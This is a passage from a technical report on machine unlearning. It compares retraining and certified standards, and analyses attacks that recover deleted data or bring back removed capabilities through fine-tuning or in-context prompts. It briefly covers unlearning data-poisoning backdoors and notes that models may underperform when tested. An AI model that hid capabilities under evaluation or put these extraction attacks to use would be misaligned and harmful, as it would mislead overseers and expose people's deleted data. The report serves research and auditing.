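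Some unlearning methods score poorly, so Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage that widens the gap directly. It penalises the model until the average gap on deleted data reaches 6. At that gap, the unlearned model gives each token of the old answer a probability about 400 times lower on average. On the largest deletion task in TOFU, the full system raised the mean score across eleven methods from 0.944 to 0.997.

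A gap this wide can make the unlearned model's answers look odd, which could let an outsider work out whose data the provider had deleted. The second stage hides the oddness by having the original model write the replies and using the unlearned model only as a detector. If the gap for a draft is too large, the system rejects the draft, blocks the words that gave the answer away and has the original model try again.

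In this report's terms, this is suppression. A patient who receives a score of 0.997 learns that the provider has two models that differ on her data, but the model answering questions is still the one trained on her notes. The provider also chose the statistic, trained a model to score well on it and calculated the result. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained either model's weights might use the gap to extract the deleted data, so their method assumes that the weights stay secret. An auditor would discover the problem by asking which weights the live system loads, with no calculation needed.

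## Whether removing the data removes the capability

Even if an auditor confirms that a developer left out the listed data, trained the model on the rest and released only that model, a regulator may still ask whether the model can do the dangerous thing. The positions differ here because a model can lose the influence of the data but keep the capability, or lose the capability while the data still influences it.

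| | Capability gone | Capability remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data influence gone | The developer retrains without any virology, and the new model can't help with dangerous viruses | The hospital retrains without the patient's notes, but the classifier still predicts her readmission from similar patients |
| Data influence remains | The hospital alters the classifier until it gets her case wrong in a way that no retrained classifier would | The developer trains the model to refuse virology questions, but a little fine-tuning brings the answers back |

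Training data can still influence a model after the capability is lost if unlearning goes too far. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers unlearn half the training images of one class. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the classifier mislabelled 61% of the forgotten images, compared with 9.5% for a classifier retrained without them. Yet a membership inference attack flagged every forgotten image as training data, compared with 77.5% for the retrained classifier. The unlearned classifier relearned the images in one pass of fine-tuning, while the retrained one needed about 17. This suggests that part of the ability was only hidden, so real cases may not fit into a single cell of the table.

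### Deleted text that a retrained model still completes

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether deleting a text from the training data stops a language model from reproducing it. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens in its training data whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted these passages and trained a new model from scratch, and did the same at three other model sizes. When they deleted only exact copies, the retrained models still completed up to 40% of the passages.

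These models are retrained references, so a weak unlearning algorithm can't explain the result. For every surviving passage they traced, Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the training data, such as genealogy pages that repeat the same sentences with a different surname. Other passages followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Their strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage. It cut the figure to about 1%, but it also removed 31% of the training text, compared with 0.05% for exact deletion. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages and a smaller model, which also completed a significant fraction of them.

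A dishonest developer could exploit this. Liu and colleagues took texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 copies of each, and replaced about half the tokens in every copy with random ones. A model with only half a billion parameters fine-tuned on these copies could reproduce the original texts, although a search of the training data for matching passages would have found nothing.

A defender of the retraining standard can reasonably reply that the forget set should have included the near-copies. That reply works for a genealogy page but not for a hazardous capability, as explained below.

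### What a certificate implies about an attack

The two standards are mathematically linked. For an elicitation procedure with fixed prompts, fine-tuning data, budget and success criterion, let p and q be the probabilities that it succeeds on the retrained reference R and the certified model U, respectively.

If the procedure involves no chance, it either works on a given model or doesn't. Let S be the set of models on which it works, so that p = P(R ∈ S) and q = P(U ∈ S). The definition of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability holds for every set of models, including this one, and therefore

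q ≤ e^ε × p + δ.

The bound also holds on average if the procedure involves chance, as with post-processing in general. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar argument using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of closeness, which no processing of the model's output can increase.

With p = 2%, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound is 2.718 × 0.02 + 0.00001, or about 5.4%. The definition also limits how far q can fall below p. The table combines all the limits for the same δ.

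| Success on the retrained reference | Success on a certified model, ε = 0.1 | Success on a certified model, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% to 2.2% | 0.7% to 5.4% |
| 10% | 9.0% to 11.1% | 3.7% to 27.2% |
| 50% | 45.2% to 54.8% | 18.4% to 81.6% |
| 95% | 94.5% to 95.5% | 86.4% to 98.2% |

If the retrained reference model has the capability, the certificate provides no assurance of safety and even implies that the certified model is dangerous. For example, if an attack works on 95% of retrained models, a valid certificate with ε = 1 guarantees that the attack works on at least 86% of certified ones.

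These probabilities average over the randomness in producing the model (the starting weights, the order of the examples and any added noise) and in the attack, but the developer releases only one model. A figure of 5.4% could mean that the attack always succeeds on about one certified model in 18 and never on the others, and the certificate doesn't show which kind the developer has released.

It could also mean that attacks occasionally succeed on every model, in which case an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt on the reference succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 200 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 98%. The 200 attempts together are a different procedure with a much higher p, for which the bound is useless. An evaluator should therefore estimate p for a whole campaign, with the budget a real attacker would have.

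The bound also assumes that the attacker works only from the released model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gives a version for attackers who have observed more, which requires the inequalities to hold conditional on those observations.

Estimating p requires retrained reference models, preferably many. The hospital could train a few dozen small classifiers and count how often an attack works, but the virology developer cannot do this.

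### Derived capabilities

The retrained reference also determines how much of a general skill should remain after unlearning. In the example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer has to make its model unlearn mathematical reasoning traces, which are worked solutions taken from another company's model. Suppose the model solves 70% of new problems, while a reference retrained without the traces would solve 55%. An unlearned model that refuses every problem in the disputed collection but still solves 70% of new ones has kept the benefit of the traces. One that solves 20% has lost mathematics it would have learned anyway. Only a model that solves about 55% is consistent with correct unlearning.

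Yoon and colleagues accept that this can be uncomfortable, since the developer loses 15 points of useful ability. A technique that preserved those points might be valuable, but they would not call it unlearning. To check for a derived capability, they recommend testing the model on problems unlike those in the forget set and comparing its score with the reference model's. They also suggest fine-tuning both models on harmless data to see whether the skill comes back faster in the unlearned one.

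Both standards require the same result for data poisoning. An attacker slips a few corrupted examples into the training data so that a secret trigger makes the model misbehave. Because the poisoned examples are the forget set, the reference model never learns the trigger, and successful unlearning removes both the examples' influence and the misbehaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to do this.

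With virology, a regulator would want the equivalent of the 20% model, whatever the reference scored.

### Why a hazard has no precise forget set

Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten how to help with bomb-making must withhold only step-by-step instructions or much of chemistry as well. They think the difficulty of finding the right documents is secondary, because the target is a policy about what the model may do, and someone would have to choose that policy before even a perfect search tool could list the documents.

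Some of the data to remove is easy to list, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, which Bogen and colleagues mention. But they also point out that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry, and few people would want a model without high-school chemistry.

Redundant training data also makes a capability harder to remove. If a textbook and a group of papers each teach the same laboratory technique, a developer could unlearn either source perfectly and the model could still explain the technique. Measuring each document's influence separately would make both sources look harmless, because removing either one alone changes little.

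*Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) proposes a remedy that describes the unwanted subject statistically. Given samples of unwanted and wanted text, the method looks for the smallest set of documents whose removal takes the training data far enough from the unwanted text while keeping it close to the wanted text. The paper proves that the chosen distances limit how much a retrained model's prediction error can change. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) explains that removing a small random selection of documents is often not enough because the subject may still influence the model through the documents that remain.

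This could give the virology developer a defensible way to build a forget set. The developer would still have to choose the samples and the distances. An average over virology text is also weak evidence about one dangerous protocol, because a model might predict such text badly in general and still be able to reproduce the protocol.

### What a model can infer or be told

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers often expect more from unlearning than it can do. Unlearning targets training data, but people usually worry about a model's outputs, which go beyond that data. In one of their examples, a model can still produce a phone number after every document containing it has been removed, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. This example is weaker than it sounds, since a string of digits is of little use to someone who doesn't know whose number it is. The example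 of the hospital's classifier is more troubling because the classifier links a correct prediction to a named patient.

Deleting more data can also remove capabilities the developer wants to keep. To stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman, a developer could remove comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue from the training data, but the generator would lose far more than Spiderman. If the developer uses a filter to suppress those images instead, the filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole still needs information about him, even if the model inside it has none.

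Users also supply information. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs a model only to explain a difficult step or describe one harmless-looking reaction. Whether that answer is dangerous depends on what the user already knows, which no change to the model's weights can control.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) develops this point into a general objection. Many models can learn from material in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. "Ununlearning" means using in-context learning to put removed knowledge back.

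Their illustration has six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer removes "tiger" perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model will reason about tigers as before. Removing those two concepts as well would leave it unable to recognise zebras.

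In the bound above, a prompt that defines a tiger is an elicitation procedure with p close to 1. It works on a model that never encountered tigers, so it works on a model with a perfect certificate. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to be imperfect because the meaning of a request depends on its context.

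The paper contains no experiments, and the strength of its argument depends on how much information the user has to supply. Describing a tiger takes one sentence, but a virology protocol might take many pages, and someone who already has those pages needs the model less. O'Brien and colleagues provide some experimental support. Their models, trained on filtered data, knew little hazardous biology but used it well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering prompts and outputs is mostly unavailable as a remedy for open-weight models.

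### Slightly altered examples

Hsu and colleagues found that an ability can persist around the deleted examples even when a model seems to have forgotten the examples themselves. They altered forgotten images slightly and compared how often unlearned and retrained classifiers still labelled them correctly. They call the ratio residual knowledge:

residual knowledge = P(the unlearned classifier is right) / P(the retrained classifier is right).

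If the unlearned classifier gets 90 of 100 altered copies right and the retrained one gets 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned classifier still benefits from having seen the original image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03. Two methods that only continued training on the retained images left the ratio about as high as it was before unlearning.

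The 7% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two classifiers retrained separately on the same data would also disagree about some altered images, and one would sometimes do better by chance. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained classifier's ratio at 1 by definition, which hides this variation. An average ratio above 1 over the whole forget set is better evidence of leftover influence.

They also try to prove that such disagreements are inevitable for inputs with many dimensions, even when the unlearned model has a valid certificate, but the proof has a gap. A lemma puts an upper limit of 2δ/(1 − e^−ε) on the probability of drawing a model that is far more likely under one procedure than under the other. Later steps treat this limit as the actual probability, which could be zero, because two identical distributions satisfy the definition for any ε and δ. Even if the probability equaled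 the limit, the result would be mild, because with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the probability would be about three in 100,000.

The (ε, δ) guarantee for a model's weights still holds, and Hsu and colleagues note that it holds after any further processing of the model. That includes altering an image and asking the model for a label, so the bound on q still applies. Their measurements do undermine a looser kind of certificate, in which the developer compares the two models' answers only on the listed examples. Agreement on those examples doesn't extend to near-copies of them, so an auditor who relies on that comparison should also test altered versions.

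Hsu and colleagues propose a remedy, RURK, which trains the classifier to fail on altered copies of the forgotten images as well. It kept the ratio near 1 for very small alterations and pushed it lower for larger ones. It also mislabelled 14.6% of the forgotten images, compared with 9.5% for the retrained classifier. RURK runs without access to a retrained model, so it can only reduce recognition and may lower it too far. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it, which is reasonable for privacy but means accepting a difference from the retrained classifier.

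### What the retraining standard was meant to settle

Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still output a deleted fact or a fabricated answer, and call such issues "orthogonal to the objective of machine unlearning". A developer who wants the model to give no answer even when authorised documents contain one is making a policy decision, and should state that policy and test against it.

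This reply works well for the hospital, because retraining without the patient's withdrawn notes gives her what she asked for, even if other patients' records support a similar prediction. Bogen and colleagues agree that removal may be enough when the complaint is that someone used data without consent, and Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their objection. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from applying the same standard to requests to remove data and requests to remove a capability.

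For virology, the reply is correct but doesn't answer the regulator's question. A safety forget set is only a guess about which documents produce the capability, and testers can check that guess by testing the retrained reference. If skilled attackers fail to get serious help from it, a certificate with a small ε extends that result to the unlearned model. A developer who retrains from scratch on filtered text doesn't need the certificate, because the released model is a draw from the reference distribution. Then q equals p, and the safety claim depends entirely on how well the testers have estimated p.

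## What each standard assumes about the adversary

How often an attack succeeds depends on who is attacking. The standards for certifying unlearning assume very different attackers, and a certificate gives no assurance about attackers its standard doesn't cover. In the table, "provider" means the hospital or developer that did the unlearning.

| Standard | What the adversary sees | What it knows | What it may do | Computing budget | Is the provider trusted? |
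|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-indistinguishability | One released model, usually with its weights | The forget set, the retain set and the algorithm, but not the random numbers used | Query, fine-tune and bring in new data, but usually not choose deletions after seeing a model | Unlimited | Yes |
| Simulation-based definition (2020 version) | Every message outsiders sent or received, before and after the deletion, plus the provider's final memory | The provider's program, and the deleted data if the adversary chose it | Send data, query and request deletions throughout | Unlimited for the final comparison | Yes |
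| Elicitation test | Outputs only, or the weights too | The subject, and sometimes the unlearning method or some of the forgotten facts | Whatever the test allows, from prompts to fine-tuning on new data | Limited, and ideally stated | Yes, to hand over the model it will release |
| Certified procedure | The provider's own records, including all the data and saved copies of the model | Everything | Alter the training log or search for substitute batches | Enough to repeat parts of the training | No, the provider is the adversary |

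### Unlimited computing but limited access

Under (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, the attacker can know every training record and the full algorithm, but not the random numbers it uses, because the inequalities hold for any set of models the attacker might choose with that knowledge. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* notes that the usual definition doesn't specify what else the attacker has observed. The paper's own definition also gives the attacker the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the protection has to come from other randomness, such as noise added during unlearning.

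The formal definition is stricter than any test because it assumes an attacker with unlimited computing. Suppose a model's weights contained a strongly encrypted copy of the patient's notes. No practical elicitation test would find them, but this attacker could try every key, so the model would fail the definition. Tu and colleagues take a middle position in their membership game by considering only "efficient" attackers, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

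*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues for assuming a weaker attacker, who has only what an outsider could reasonably possess. In one of its examples, the decisions of a hospital's classifier depend only on a few borderline patients. If one of them withdraws, the traditional definition requires the hospital to match a classifier trained on everyone who remains. The system-aware definition lets it retrain on the remaining borderline patients alone. This takes less computation, but the result may differ from full retraining.

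An elicitation test can give the attacker full access to the weights, but it always limits the attacker's time and skill. For example, Che and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 50 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues for 10,000. A model may also underperform when tested, so a low score doesn't always reflect what it can do.

The standards also differ in who they assume the adversary is. Only certification of the procedure assumes that the developer may be dishonest, which is sensible because dishonest providers can game some verification schemes. But it doesn't cover outside attackers, so even a flawless training log doesn't show what an outsider could extract from the model.

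### Comparing the model before and after

Most certified and exact methods, including full retraining, don't cover what an attacker inferred before the deletion, as *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes.

In the earlier example, the average hospital stay was 6.2 days for 1,000 patients and about 6.16 days after one patient withdrew. Anyone who saw both averages, unrounded, can multiply each by its number of patients and subtract. The totals are 6,200 and 6,154 days, so the patient who left had stayed 46 days. The hospital unlearned her data exactly, with ε = δ = 0, but the change in the average revealed it. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to the definition of unlearning, which restricts what the outputs are but lacks the limit a privacy definition needs on what they reveal.

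Bertran, Tang and colleagues extended this subtraction to whole records in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. Their attacker has the weights of a simple model before and after one person's deletion, plus some public data from the same population, but none of the training data. For linear regression, the two sets of weights satisfy

C × (weights before − weights after) = a × x,

where x is the deleted record, C describes how the features vary together in the training data, and a is a single number. The change in the weights therefore gives away the record up to a scale factor, which the attack can also recover. The attacker doesn't know C, but public data provides a good estimate.

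Bertran and colleagues deleted people one at a time from census data for three US states, retrained income regressions from scratch after each deletion, and recovered the deleted records almost perfectly. People would normally consider these models safe to publish, because they explained only 28% to 35% of the variation in income and a strong membership inference attack on a single model did little better than guessing. The recovery attack also worked on simple image classifiers, though less exactly, and on one type of income classifier it did only about as well as a much cruder method. Deep networks are harder to attack this way because the attack's formula is only approximate for them.

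For language models, *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who has both the old and new versions of a model, or saved outputs from the old one, and knows the first half of each deleted text. The researchers made the old versions by fine-tuning models on a collection of texts, and the new versions by fine-tuning the same starting models without a tenth of those texts. The attacker looks for continuations to which the old model gives a higher probability than the new one does. The table gives the percentage of deleted news texts whose second half the attacker reproduced exactly.

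| Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

Deletion worked very well against an attacker who had only the new model. An attacker with both the old and new models recovered more than they could have without the deletion, though for the larger model most of the leak came from the old version. Wu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should consider attackers who have earlier copies of the model.

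*TRACE* (October 2026) removes the need to know how each text begins. It targets approximate unlearning, which edits the old model instead of retraining it. The attacker has the weights of both models but no information about the deleted texts. The edit mostly changes the numbers that represent words from those texts, so comparing the two models shows which words to consider. The attack then searches for sequences of these words that are likely under the old model but unlikely under the new one.

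On TOFU and a collection of news sentences, *TRACE* exactly reconstructed between 61% and 96% of the deleted texts, depending on the model and which of six unlearning methods the developer used. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the range was 90% to 96%. A version of the attack that ranked candidates using only the old model recovered only 8% to 38%. The developer usually deleted eight texts at a time, but when it deleted 128, the attack still recovered 71% to 74%. Compressing the unlearned model to 4-bit weights did not change the rate of exact recovery.

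Exact retraining protected the deleted texts much better than approximate unlearning did. On the news sentences, the attack exactly recovered 5% of the deleted texts after retraining and 51% after approximate unlearning. The figure for approximate unlearning fell to 28% when the attacker could see only word probabilities, not the model's weights.

The high recovery rates partly reflect how thoroughly the models had memorised the texts. Most models had been trained on a small dataset for five passes. In one test, the recovery rate rose from 51% after four passes to 84% after six, so a text that appears once in a huge training set would probably be harder to recover. The experiments also included biology texts from WMDP, but only from its harmless material, so these results aren't evidence about recovering dangerous knowledge.

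Developers have good reasons to keep old versions, including audits. The training logs described earlier, which serve as evidence for auditors, contain many saved copies of the weights, so a thief who stole a log would have what these attacks need. A developer who keeps such a log should list access to it among the adversary's capabilities in the certificate.

### Leaks about people whose data stays

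Deletion can also expose the data of people who never asked for it, even when the model is perfectly retrained. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) used membership inference attacks to measure a milder form of this exposure. They built on an earlier finding, the "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the records most exposed to such attacks exposes other records that had been safe.

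Their attacker can query an image classifier before and after a deletion and has similar data for training imitation models. Even an older attack that uses only one model at a time recognised about 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before the deletion and over 90% after retraining. On TinyImageNet, another image collection, the rate rose from 72% to at least 83%. A new attack that uses both models reached about 95% on each collection.

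These percentages count only retained images, so an attack that called every image training data would score 100%. A better measure is how often the new attack correctly sorts images into deleted, retained and never used, which guessing would do a third of the time. After full retraining, the attack scored 92.5% on TinyImageNet but only 59.3% on a third collection, CINIC-10. Both scores beat guessing, but the risk varies a lot with the data. Of the three defences Fu and colleagues tried, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy.

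### Requests made after seeing the model

Many proofs assume that people decide whether to withdraw their data without looking at the model. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) consider this unrealistic because people may ask for deletion in response to what a model reveals about them. They show that such requests, which they call adaptive, can break an otherwise perfect guarantee.

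Their example uses SISA, the sharding method described earlier. Suppose a hospital has 900 records, each stored twice, and distributes the 1,800 copies at random over three shards. The model for each shard is a lookup table that gives the right answer for records in that shard and a blank for all others. The three models then vote on the output.

For about 600 records, the two copies land in different shards, so two models give the right answer and outvote the third. For the other 300 or so, both copies land in the same shard, and two blank answers outvote one right answer. An attacker who can only query the system finds out which records it gets right and requests the deletion of exactly those. The hospital removes them and retrains the affected shards as promised. The system now gets all 300 or so remaining records wrong. If the hospital had started again with those records and a new random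 split, the system would have got about 200 right.

Anyone could tell these two outcomes apart. Gupta and colleagues prove that this system does not satisfy the definition for any ε, however large, if δ and the permitted chance of failure are both below a quarter. It does satisfy the definition, with ε = δ = 0, when the requests are fixed in advance. The proof for fixed requests relies on the remaining records being randomly distributed over the shards, as they would be after a fresh start. An adaptive attacker chooses what to delete based on where the copies landed, so the remaining records are no longer randomly distributed.

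The effect also appeared in SISA systems of two and six neural networks trained on three standard image datasets. The attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose network was most confident about it, then deleted images from half the shards. Adding a modest amount of noise during training defeated this attack but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Other methods already withstand adaptive requests, including full retraining with new random numbers and methods that draw their random numbers only after the request arrives, such as those of Guo, Sekhari and their colleagues. For methods that don't, Gupta and colleagues prove that a developer can repair the guarantee by using differential privacy to hide the random choices made in training. They admit that the bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings.

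*Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that even a guarantee that covers adaptive requests can leave deleted data exposed. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a message board. An attacker reads Alice's message and has it deleted, then has Bob's deleted if Alice mentioned him and Charlie's if she didn't. Alice's message is gone, but the other missing message, Bob's or Charlie's, shows whether she mentioned Bob. Perfect retraining on the remaining messages would preserve this clue.

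Researchers still don't agree on what counts as a fixed request. Gupta and colleagues require requests to be independent of every published model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) lets people see the first model, as long as they choose their requests before any update. Its example is a company that lets the public query a model and request deletions before it publishes the weights. Bob queries the model, finds nothing about himself and makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together, and the published model repeats Bob's personal information when he can no longer do anything about it.

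Cianfarani and Cohen also consider groups that coordinate their withdrawals to damage a model. In their image experiments, carefully chosen requests did clearly more damage than the random ones often used to evaluate unlearning. Certification methods still rely on the simpler assumption. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026), also from October, requires requests to be independent of all the released models, so a certificate based on such a proof wouldn't cover a patient who withdrew because she disliked the classifier's prediction about her.

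### Which adversary fits each case

For the patient's notes, the hospital should assume the adversary is an outsider, such as an insurer, who saved the classifier's answers from before she withdrew, can query it again, and may know much of what is in her file. The weights stay on the hospital's servers, so the linear-regression attack doesn't apply directly, but attacks that compare predictions might. The hospital could reduce the risk by returning only "high" or "low", without probabilities. It should also expect adaptive requests, which full retraining overnight can handle. If the patient doesn't trust the hospital, she also needs an auditor who assumes it might cheat.

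For hazardous virology, the attacker has the weights, published papers, a rented graphics processor and as much time as they like. Whether they can identify the deleted documents hardly matters. Assuming a single released model is reasonable only if the developer has never published an earlier version, because an attacker who has one can query it and ignore the unlearned model. A test should allow the attacker up to roughly the resources they would need to get the same help without this model. It should not allow unlimited computing, since somebody with enough of it could train their own virology model from the literature.

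## How far certified unlearning has got, and how its guarantees fare under audit

An attacker with the weights can run any computation on them, and only a proof about the weights covers all those computations in advance. A developer who wants that protection needs an algorithm that takes less compute than retraining and whose proof applies to the developer's kind of model. Such algorithms exist for linear models and neural networks, but in neural networks the noise they add can destroy most of what the original model had learned.

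### One jump to the new minimum

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its training loss, the error that training minimises, is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. When a patient withdraws, the bowl changes slightly and its bottom moves. Guo and colleagues go to the new bottom in one jump, called a Newton step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ.

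Here Δ is the patient's contribution to the slope of the loss at the old weights, and H describes how the loss on the remaining patients curves in each direction. If the loss is squared error, it is exactly quadratic and the jump lands on the retrained weights, so ε = 0. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the jump lands slightly off, and the slope remaining there could reveal something about the patient.

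To hide it, Guo and colleagues tilt the loss in a random direction during the original training. The standard deviation of this tilt, σ, sets a budget for leftover slope:

budget = σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

Each removal uses at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)) of the budget, where n is the number of patients and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose a hospital has 100,001 patients and chooses λ = 0.01, σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Its budget is 0.23 and each removal may use up to 0.1, so it can process two requests before it has to retrain. A bound calculated from the actual data is several orders of magnitude smaller, so the budget lasts much longer. Unusual records use more of the budget. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, removing oddly shaped images used the most.

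With this method, one removal from a scene classifier trained on a million pictures took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. The classifier could handle over 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but supporting that many lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

Only the last layer of that classifier was linear. Its inputs came from a large neural network trained on a billion Instagram images. Guo and colleagues treated the images as public and left the network unchanged, so the certificate does not protect the people who posted the images. If no public data is available, the developer can train the lower network with differential privacy and apply the Newton step to the last layer. On photographs of house numbers at ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

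### How many people can leave

The figure quoted earlier from Sekhari and colleagues, that a developer can delete about n/d^(1/4) of n examples from a model with d weights, comes from the error of the Newton step. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* restates their bound. After m deletions, the distance between the jump's landing point and the true minimum is at most

2ML²m² / (μ³n²).

L limits how steep the loss can be, M limits how quickly its curvature can change, and μ is the smallest curvature it can have. The noise on each weight has to be proportional to this distance. Across d weights, the length of the whole noise vector grows by a factor of √d, so it is proportional to √d × (m/n)². It stays below a fixed limit only if m stays below a constant multiple of n/d^(1/4).

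The μ³ in the denominator is a weak point, because halving the smallest curvature makes the bound eight times larger. Pandey and colleagues show that the assumptions fail when a model has about as many weights as training examples, even for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is split among all n examples, so the curvature guaranteed by each example's share shrinks towards zero as n grows. Their proof avoids this assumption but allows far fewer deletions. The number of deletions must grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is about 32 for a million examples.

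Deletion requests are also rarely a random sample. Many patients of one clinic might withdraw together after a data leak. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that the Newton step is then less accurate and the bound on its error much looser, so the developer has to add more noise. In their test on CIFAR-10, the unlearned model fell further behind the retrained one as the deletions became less representative. They propose replacing the single step with several shorter ones, each short enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

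A certified Newton step would work for the hospital if its classifier were linear. But the hospital can already retrain overnight, which gives ε = 0 with no added noise, so the only gain would be speed.

### Adding noise to a neural network

The loss of a neural network has many low points, so there is no single minimum to jump to. The simplest certified method, output perturbation, needs no assumptions about the loss. The developer treats the weights as one long vector, shrinks it to length C₀ if it is longer, and adds bell-shaped noise to every weight. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use it as a baseline, with standard deviation

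σ = C₀ × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 9.69 and σ is about 194. In a network with 20,000 weights, a weight vector of length 20 has weights of typical size 0.14 or so. The noise vector has a length of about 194 × √20,000, or 27,400, which is about 1,370 times that of the weight vector.

A smaller C₀ doesn't help, because it shrinks the weights and the noise equally. Their ratio depends only on ε, δ and the number of weights. For the virology developer's 8 billion weights, the noise vector would be about 870,000 times longer than the weight vector.

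The noise has to be this large because the method doesn't use what the old model and the retrained reference have in common. It allows for the possibility that they point in opposite directions, even though they share nearly all their training data.

### Rewinding the training

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) uses the data that the original and retrained models share. The developer trains for T steps and saves a copy of the weights K steps before the end. When someone withdraws their data, the developer reloads that copy, trains for K steps on the retain set and adds noise once. The retrained reference model would have followed a similar path from the same starting weights, so the proof only has to bound how far the two paths can diverge.

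The proof requires ordinary gradient descent in which every step uses the whole dataset. It also requires known limits on the gradient (the slope of the loss), G, and on its rate of change, L. With step size η, the noise is

σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε),

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) × (1 + ηL)^K.

h(K) contains powers because a small difference between two paths can grow at every later step. The table gives the noise, in units of G/L, when 1% of the data is deleted after 100 training steps, with ηL = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

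| Steps repeated, out of 100 | Noise on each weight |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1,387 |
| 90 | 833 |
| 99 | 123 |
| 100 | 0 |

In the same units, all of training can move the weight vector by at most 10. Even if the developer repeats 99 of the 100 steps, the formula requires noise twelve times that large on every weight. With these settings, the only useful choice is to repeat all 100 steps, which is retraining.

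Mu and Klabjan's own experiments are more encouraging, but they don't meet the conditions of the proof. A small network trained on intensive-care records predicted whether a hospital stay would exceed a week about equally well before and after unlearning. They also unlearned face images from ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights. They trained on batches instead of the whole dataset in both cases, estimated G and L by sampling, and used a fixed noise level of 0.01 in their main comparisons. These results are evidence about a practical method inspired by the theorem, and the ResNet-18 runs are not examples of certified unlearning.

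### Noisy fine-tuning, step by step

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the shape of the loss or how the developer trained the original model. They spread the noise over many steps of fine-tuning:

1. Shrink the weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch from the retain set, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Move the weights against this gradient, and pull them towards zero with strength λ.
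4. Add a fresh dose of noise to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the proof gives the desired ε and δ, then fine-tune normally on the retain set without noise.

In symbols, one step is

x_(t+1) = x_t − γ(clip(g_t) + λx_t) + noise,

where x is the weight vector, g is the gradient and γ is the learning rate. The fine-tuning in step 5 doesn't weaken the guarantee because it uses no deleted data, so it is post-processing.

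The proof imagines two runs of this procedure, one starting from the old model and the other from a model trained without the forget set. At the start they are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use the same retained data, but their gradients can differ, which may push them up to 2γC₁ further apart at each step. Over T steps, the noise has to hide a total gap of 2C₀ + 2γC₁T. If each dose hides an equal share of it, then without the pull towards zero the required noise is

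σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

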